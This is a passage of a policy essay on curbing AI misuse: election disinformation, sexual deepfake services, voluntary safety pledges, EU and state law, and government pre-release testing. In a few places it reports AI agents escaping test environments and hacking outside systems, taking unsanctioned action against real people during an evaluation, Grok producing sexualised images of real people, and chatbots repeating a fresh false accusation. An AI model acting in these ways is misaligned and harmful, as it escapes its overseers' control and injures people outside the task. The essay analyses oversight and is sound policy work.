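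People who study disinformation often give too little weight to the free-speech objection to official pressure. A law that bans a kind of speech is public and courts can review it, but an official who phones a platform may get a post removed without a law, a hearing or any notice to its author. The platform has little reason to resist, since the same government brings antitrust cases and writes the rules on its liability. Because the author rarely learns why the post was removed, the pressure is also hard to prove in court.

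Official warnings can also contribute to bad decisions. In October 2020 Twitter and Facebook restricted a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which was genuine, after the FBI had warned them in general terms to expect leaks of hacked material. In early 2021 Facebook began removing claims that covid-19 was man-made, then stopped a few months later when people began to take the idea of a laboratory origin more seriously. Even foreign propaganda has some legal protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

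The danger exists whichever party is in power. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after Trump's Justice Department demanded it.

Defenders of early warning answer that telling a platform who controls an account is different from asking it to remove an opinion. An account run from St Petersburg by someone posing as a Texan is deceptive whether it posts about abortion or football. This argument is good for the 2018 accounts but poor for the complaints about Americans that CISA forwarded. It is also weaker when a real American influencer repeats a Russian story, whether for money or out of conviction.

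The distinction suggests that agencies could limit their tips to evidence of who controls an account, record every tip and publish the record after the election. Public attribution of the kind used in 2024 needs fewer safeguards, because it removes no content and lets people judge the evidence.

### The US retreat and the 2026 midterms

The Trump administration went much further than setting limits and began closing the offices that did this work. On 20 January 2025 the president signed an order against what it called federal censorship. The attorney general disbanded the FBI's task force in February, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In August the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on such campaigns. Much of this work was tracking foreign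 governments, and the free-speech objection is not a reason to stop that.

By October 2026 the federal government's cooperation with states and industry was weakening, according to people interviewed by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*. That month a Russian operation targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* allow a fairly precise timeline:

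1. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a month-old X account with few followers posted two videos falsely accusing Talarico of misconduct. A network of 15 apparent bots shared the post immediately.
2. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. Other accounts then pushed it in replies to politicians and journalists.
3. Within 24 hours that video had roughly 857,000 views. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it.
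4. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones. The other two large accounts had deleted their posts.

Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for filming actors and using AI to change their faces. X had its best chance of containing the video in the first 12 hours, when only a new account and 15 bots were spreading it. X had already flagged the account as possibly using a proxy to hide its location. An FBI tip that morning might have helped, but nobody can know whether the old task force would have had one.

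The chatbots' role in this is newer. When a claim has just appeared, there may be no reliable reporting on it, which researchers call a data void. A chatbot that answers anyway gives the claim more credibility than a stranger's post could. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September. Warning users that the sources were thin or very recent would have been better than repeating the accusation, and the companies could have done this without knowing that the video was fake.

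Two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, told reporters about the Russian activity after reading a classified report. In *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, the partisan newsletter writer Shalev (2026) found no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or CISA by the night before the election. In 2024 they had taken a day to name Russia. Voters can easily dismiss a warning as partisan when it comes only from the targeted candidate's party. Before the midterms, the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, had urged the government to resume tracking such campaigns and alerting platforms.

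Himes said there was no indication that foreign governments could interfere with the voting itself. View counts are also a poor measure of how many votes changed. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, argues that people overestimated generative AI's influence on the 2024 elections because mass persuasion is difficult and target audiences are hard to reach. The weak results of "Stop News" fit this argument. The argument is less reassuring about an accusation made late in a campaign to anger or frighten people, because researchers told NPR that the aim may be to affect turnout rather than opinions.

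Foreign operations were also a small part of the AI-made political content that Americans saw. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The 2024 figure is so low that better detection may explain part of the rise. Much of this content carried no disclosure that AI had made it.

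Measures against fake accounts don't apply to advertisements that real campaigns openly buy. States have tried to regulate the content instead, but a federal court struck down California's 2024 ban on deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment. Most states with laws on election deepfakes require a disclosure rather than ban the content, and few have faced legal challenges, according to *AI and Elections*, an analysis by the US policy institute R Street.

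### Europe regulates the platform

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess how their services could harm elections, reduce those risks, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

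The Act regulates how platforms work and does not ban disinformation, most of which is legal in Europe. The Commission can therefore penalise a company for failing to act against bot networks without ordering it to delete a particular opinion. The Act's duties are also public, which partly answers the objection to private phone calls. But a platform that fears a large fine may still remove too much, and the Commission has considerable freedom to decide which risks a company should have reduced. The US government calls the Act censorship, and in December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States.

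Enforcement has been slow compared with an election campaign. Romania's constitutional court cancelled the first round of a presidential election on 6 December 2024, after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok eleven days later. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came two years after it opened that case. One violation is directly relevant to fake accounts, because X sold blue checkmarks that looked like proof of identity without meaningfully checking who the buyers were.

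### The 2024 elections accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI in elections. They promised to develop ways of marking and detecting AI-made content, assess their models for this risk, look for deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it, share what they learned and tell the public about their policies.

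The accord covered only that year's elections, and only images, audio and video. It did not cover the persuasive text that Buchanan and colleagues had studied, and text is what ChatGPT and Claude mainly produce. It also had no penalties, deadlines or compulsory reports.

The Brennan Center reviewed the companies' performance in early 2025 and found that many had taken some of the promised steps, but that uneven reporting and a lack of independent checks made it hard to judge how well they had kept their commitments. The feared flood of deepfakes did not occur in the 2024 elections, but this is weak evidence that the accord worked, because nobody knows how many deepfakes there would have been without it.

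### Sexual deepfake services

Websites and apps that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes need paying customers, so they depend on well-known companies more than state propagandists do. In July 2025 the news site Indicator examined 85 such websites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 had used Google's sign-in system. Indicator estimated that the sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and might be earning up to $36 million a year.

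Losing one of these services can shut a site down. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 and said that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. Payment companies can also push sites to change their policies. In the same month, Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models made to imitate real people, partly because of pressure from payment firms. App stores have been less strict. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 apps that could digitally undress people in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Both companies then removed many of them.

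Companies often acted only after journalists or researchers complained, although their own rules already prohibited these uses. Deepfake services can also adapt by replacing Google's sign-in with an email address, or card payments with cryptocurrency. But every extra step drives away some customers. A deepfake service closes if it has too few customers, whereas a government may keep funding propaganda even if nobody reads it.

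In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to operate a removal process:

1. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that its publication was not consensual.
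2. The platform removes the image as soon as possible, and at most 48 hours after receiving a valid request.
3. It also makes reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't comply. The free-speech case against this law is weaker than the case against pressure over political posts, because the duty is public and a fake nude contributes very little to debate. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation still object that 48 hours is too short to check a doubtful request. The law protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, but it does not require them to let the person who posted it respond. Someone could therefore use false requests to suppress legal pornography or an embarrassing news photo. A penalty for knowingly false requests and a quick appeal would reduce this risk without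 delaying genuine removals.

For victims, 48 hours can be too long. The Talarico video got more than half a million views in 24 hours, and a fake nude can reach everyone at a school in an afternoon. The removal duty also applies to the platform where an image appears and does little about the tool that made it. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. Victims could not have kept up by filing requests one at a time, but X and Grok's developer, xAI, could restrict the feature for everyone at once.

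## Voluntary commitments, codes of practice and misuse guidelines

xAI could restrict Grok's image feature because it chose to, and most of the controls along the chain from chip to audience also depend on some company's choice. Since 2023 governments have tried to influence those choices mainly through voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal force of their own. The US government has also drafted technical guidance that companies may follow or ignore. The European Union has a code of practice, a detailed set of measures that a company can adopt to show that it obeys the AI Act. California and New York have passed statutes with fines.

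| Instrument | Who wrote it | Who signed or must comply | What it requires on misuse | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | White House and companies | 7 companies, later 16 | Test for misuse, protect model parameters, share information | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korea with companies | 16 companies, later 20 | Set limits on severe risks and publish a safety framework | Nobody | None |
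| NIST AI 800-1, drafts of 2024 and 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Nobody | Identify, measure and reduce misuse risk | Nobody | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Mainly Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by press accounts | 6 companies | Monitor cyber, biological and chemical capabilities | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Ditchley Foundation with participants | Participants known, signatories unclear | Nothing specific | Nobody | None |
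| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Independent experts | Companies that choose to sign; the AI Act binds the others too | Assess and reduce risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | European Commission | Fines under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
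| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State legislature | Much the same developers | Much the same duties | New office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. To limit misuse, the companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft, and to share information about attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made audio and images.

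*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all 16 companies against a rubric based on the eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. These scores imply that the other ten companies averaged less than 50%.

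The companies scored lowest on protecting model parameters, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. The rubric gives no credit for anything kept private, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, so a zero doesn't mean that a company left its models unguarded. Still, outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise they cannot check.

The study finds that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public. The wording was also vague. For example, companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", which almost any spending would satisfy. More than two years later, the study found that public information still left it highly uncertain what the companies had done to keep their promises.

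The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, to explain how they would stay below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting this out before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

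Twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025, when Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, released *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would accept or named a capability that would make them pause development.

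These percentages can't be compared with the White House scores, because Stelling and colleagues measured how good the frameworks were rather than whether companies had kept a promise. A company could do everything it promised in Seoul and still score 8%. Other companies had not done everything they promised. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed in Seoul but was not among the twelve. This gap matters more than it did in 2024 because Zhipu's newest open model can now build complete exploits without help.

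### NIST's guidance on misuse

The most detailed American document on misuse is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. NIST's AI Safety Institute published the first draft of the document, numbered NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. "Dual-use" here means useful for both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes.

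Suppose a developer plans a model that will be much better at programming than its last one. Following the guidance would involve roughly these steps:

1. Before training, the developer writes down who might misuse the model and how, such as a criminal gang with moderate skills that wants to break into hospitals. It estimates the new model's abilities from smaller or earlier models.
2. It decides how much misuse risk would be unacceptable and plans what to do if the model reaches that level.
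3. It protects the parameters in proportion to the harm a thief could do with them, and delays training if it can't yet protect them well enough.
4. It measures the model's relevant abilities and has skilled testers try to defeat the safeguards.
5. It releases the model only when the remaining risk is acceptable, perhaps to a small group first.
6. After release, it watches for misuse and adjusts the safeguards.
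7. It publishes enough about its methods and results for outsiders to judge them.

The second draft added advice on cyber, chemical and biological misuse, and on the role of cloud companies and other firms in the supply chain. It also put more weight on marginal risk, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. If a gang would succeed in 5% of its attempts with existing tools and 8% with the new model, the marginal risk is three percentage points.

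Marginal risk is a fair test of one release, and it doesn't count information that anyone can find in a library against open models. But it can hide a steady rise in total risk. If five developers in turn each release a model that raises the gang's success rate by three percentage points, the rate goes from 5% to 20%, and each developer can truthfully report a small increase. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as the year before the first of these releases.

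NIST published the second draft of the guidance in January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the guidance. Comments closed in March, and in June the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST does not seem to have published a final version. Developers can still use the draft, and much of it resembles what the leading companies now do, but nobody checks whether they follow it.

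### The White House accord of September 2026

The next American pledge came after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump held a lunch for technology executives, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the name used in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers the term.

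The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports list under its parent company, SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
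2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

Large companies check their financial accounts in a similar way. The arrangement is sensible because staff who build a control are badly placed to judge it, and a board committee can overrule a product manager who wants to release a model early. But the companies decide what the controls should achieve. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, several already had such controls, which had not always worked.

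The accord only partly addresses misuse. Its language on hacking concerns models that act in unintended ways, which leaves out a criminal who deliberately tells a model to attack a bank. Deutscher reads the clause more broadly, as a call for systems that block models from launching cyberattacks. Monitoring dangerous capabilities also helps, because a company needs to know what a model can do before it decides who may use it. But none of the four layers deals with checking customers, monitoring accounts or finding influence operations.

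Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and one of the accord's signatories, was apparently also its main author. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports from Semafor and Politico that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had sat together at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Two of Politico's sources added that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

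Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Microsoft asked for compulsory customer checks in its December white paper, so its missing signature is poor evidence that it opposes rules in general.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

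It originally had no dates either. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
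| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum in-house standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Because the new commitments have dates, journalists can at least ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. But the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and they only "aim" to hold the board meeting. They will also hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. Each company sets its own standards, so passing an audit at Meta may not mean the same as passing one at Anthropic.

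None of the five dated steps involves publishing the auditor's findings, which repeats the main fault of the 2023 commitments. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but says it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed one.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A day after the companies agreed those deadlines, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the publication of ten principles for human-centred AI. The principles are named after the Scottish estate where the King had met AI leaders in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with the participants, who included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

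The principles reported in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) include caution at the frontier, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. Others concern the environment, work, education and sharing AI's benefits fairly. A developer could cite caution at the frontier as a reason to withhold a model that is good at hacking, but the principles don't define how much hacking ability is too much.

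It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only participants and contributors, which fits Faisal's account better.

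The foundation says it did not want to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge the principles as failed regulation. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but told engineers they would have to put them into practice. For Lazar, that means deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being able to intervene when something goes wrong.

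### Europe's code and the Commission's powers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its duties under the Act, while a company that refuses must show this another way.

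OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta was the most prominent company to reject the code, though its chief executive later drafted the American accord, while Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse.

The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act normally identifies by training compute. Signatories assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. Harmful manipulation includes at least the more ambitious influence operations, which the American instruments barely address. Before release, the company sends the Commission a report on the model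 and its safeguards. It normally must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

The code gives examples of safeguards that companies can choose from, including training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. RLHF is therefore one accepted safeguard among several, and a developer has to show that its combination of safeguards is strong enough for the risk.

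Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents. If they are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, through the model's interface or source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that turnover, or €600 million.

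The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase is an awkward description of a test the developer meant to keep in a sealed environment. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, which expressly includes risks from a model's development. If that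 argument succeeds, the Commission will be able to examine models before their release; otherwise, developers will face few consequences under the Act for accidents at that stage.

Either way, the cases would concern actions that models took without instruction. The Commission has not yet shown how it would treat a developer whose released model helped thousands of criminals because its safeguards were weak.

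### State laws that make companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 turns the idea behind the Seoul commitments into a legal duty. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. The company must review the framework every year and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

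The law bans materially false or misleading statements about how the company is following its framework, which can give legal force to a promise made elsewhere. If Google wrote the outside audit from the White House accord into its California framework and then skipped it, the attorney general could sue, whereas skipping an audit promised only in the accord would just embarrass the company.

But each company chooses how much to promise in its framework. It is easier for the attorney general to identify a breach if the company has promised outside tests of every new model than if it has promised them "where appropriate". A cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording, and SB 53 does not require companies to hire outside evaluators. The EU code does better because the experts who wrote it did not work for the companies, and the Commission can reject a framework that is too weak.

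SB 53's definition of "catastrophic" also excludes most misuse. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A cyberattack is listed if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal closely directs may not count. Ordinary fraud and influence operations fall outside the definition.

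The fine for a violation is up to $1 million. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every half hour in the first half of 2026. The prospect of a public lawsuit probably deters companies more than the fine does.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect the day after the accord's first deadline, imposes much the same duties. Its main addition is an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. California left enforcement to its attorney general, who has many other responsibilities, so New York's dedicated staff may notice a weak framework sooner.

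### The case for pledges and the case for law

The best argument for voluntary rules is speed. According to press accounts, the White House accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. By then, models had abilities that hardly anyone had in mind when drafting the first version. But signing quickly helps less if companies are slow to carry out their commitments, and three months after signing they will have just begun to hire auditors.

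Trump based his argument on expertise. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, according to Duball, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Developers do understand their models better than any regulator, but the accord Trump signed depends on outside auditors examining those models, which is hard to reconcile with his argument. If auditors can do this work for a company's board, they can also do it for a regulator.

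Flexibility is another advantage. Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), he calls it in many ways a positive step but adds that it leaves questions unanswered. A statute that named particular tests would become outdated. SB 53 and the EU code mostly avoid this by making companies keep a framework up to date, without fixing its technical contents in law.

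The signatories disagree about how far the accord should go. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for slower frontier development, both described it as "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

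Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects self-regulation and told NPR that the only way to reduce AI's harms was through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Competition is the strongest reason to want a law. A company that delays a model to improve its safeguards can lose customers to a rival that never signed a pledge, or that signed one and did nothing. A law reduces that disadvantage among the developers it covers.

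Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress in an open letter in early December 2026 for immediate legislation with safety disclosures, human oversight and a separate AI regulator to enforce duties on major developers. The proposal will reach a new Congress with a Democratic majority in January, but Trump still opposes federal legislation.

Liability could work without a new regulator, because victims would sue and judges would decide whether the developer had been careless. OpenAI already faces a class action over the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The risk of damages gives companies a reason to pay for safeguards that inspectors have not thought of.

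Liability is hard to apply to misuse in practice, though. A company whose network is wrecked may be able to show which model the attacker used, especially if the developer kept logs. Someone who lost their savings to a well-written scam email usually can't, and voters misled by fake accounts have no obvious claim for damages. Even when the victim can identify the model, a court has to divide the blame between the developer and the criminal. A regulator that could inspect safeguards before anyone was harmed would not have to wait for that evidence.

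## Government testing of models before release

American and British officials examine some frontier models before release, but only when the developer agrees. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 gives the lead role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, and keeps the test classified. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its results. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with much stronger defences than those it had used before.

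### What a tester receives and what it can do with the result

Government testers need access to the model, usually with fewer restrictions than customers have. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. With every filter on, a refusal would show only that the model refused that request. Governments want to know what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, because a criminal may later find a jailbreak or steal the parameters.

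Testers can give a model single tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, or run it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practice attacks. They can also attack the model's safeguards, or compare how well people do a task with and without the model. A developer that takes part may have to answer probing questions about the model's design, training data and earlier test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress.

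Neither AISI nor its American counterpart can forbid a release. If their testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, they can tell the developer, which may strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. They can also warn the hospitals and advise on who should get the model first.

Testing under loose conditions can itself do harm. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Government testers therefore need containment at least as good as the containment they expect from developers.

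### From the 2024 agreements to CAISSI

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and at about the same time the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, its standards agency. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting or include every frontier developer. The British institute also relied on voluntary access. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both.

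The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the US Department of Commerce announced that the American one would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). The centre's tasks included voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, according to SSTI, a US organisation that follows innovation policy. The department also told it to evaluate models with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These last two tasks conflict, because a foreign regulator may wonder whether a reassuring result from the centre is an impartial finding or an argument against regulation.

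In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI took its latest name, CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term. NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes the center as industry's main contact in the US government for testing, although by the time of the renaming the president had given the most sensitive tests to other agencies.

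### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after pulling an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, sets up the following process:

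1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of advanced hacking ability. The benchmark has a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The NSA's director makes the designation after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
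3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other "trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids.
5. The developer decides when to release the model more widely. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

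The 30-day period is a maximum, and it ends when the partners get the model, not when the public does. If the government received a model on 1 March and used the whole period, a power company might get it on 31 March and everyone else some time later. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' head start lasts or what a developer should do if the test goes badly.

In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien collect criticisms on these points from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Theo Bearman wants the framework to spell out how companies will act on the findings before they release a model further. Bearman also warns that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers allowed them, and says agencies should therefore be able to use the full 30 days.

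The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. Bearman would extend the test to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to automated AI research. O'Brien would also include models that a company never intends to release, because developers use their strongest models internally first. Outsiders are less likely to misuse those models, but an employee or a thief still could.

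The clause on licensing only stops officials from using this part of the order to create a licence. The government keeps its other powers, and Congress could still pass a law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, which developers will remember when deciding whether to volunteer.

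The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps. The government did not publish the framework, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) called the measures secret. In October, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) found that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no explicit criteria for choosing trusted partners. No public version of the framework seems to have appeared since.

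### The Zero Energy test

AISI's test of OpenAI's models shows much more clearly what such an evaluation involves. The institute built a cyber range called Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up in detail.

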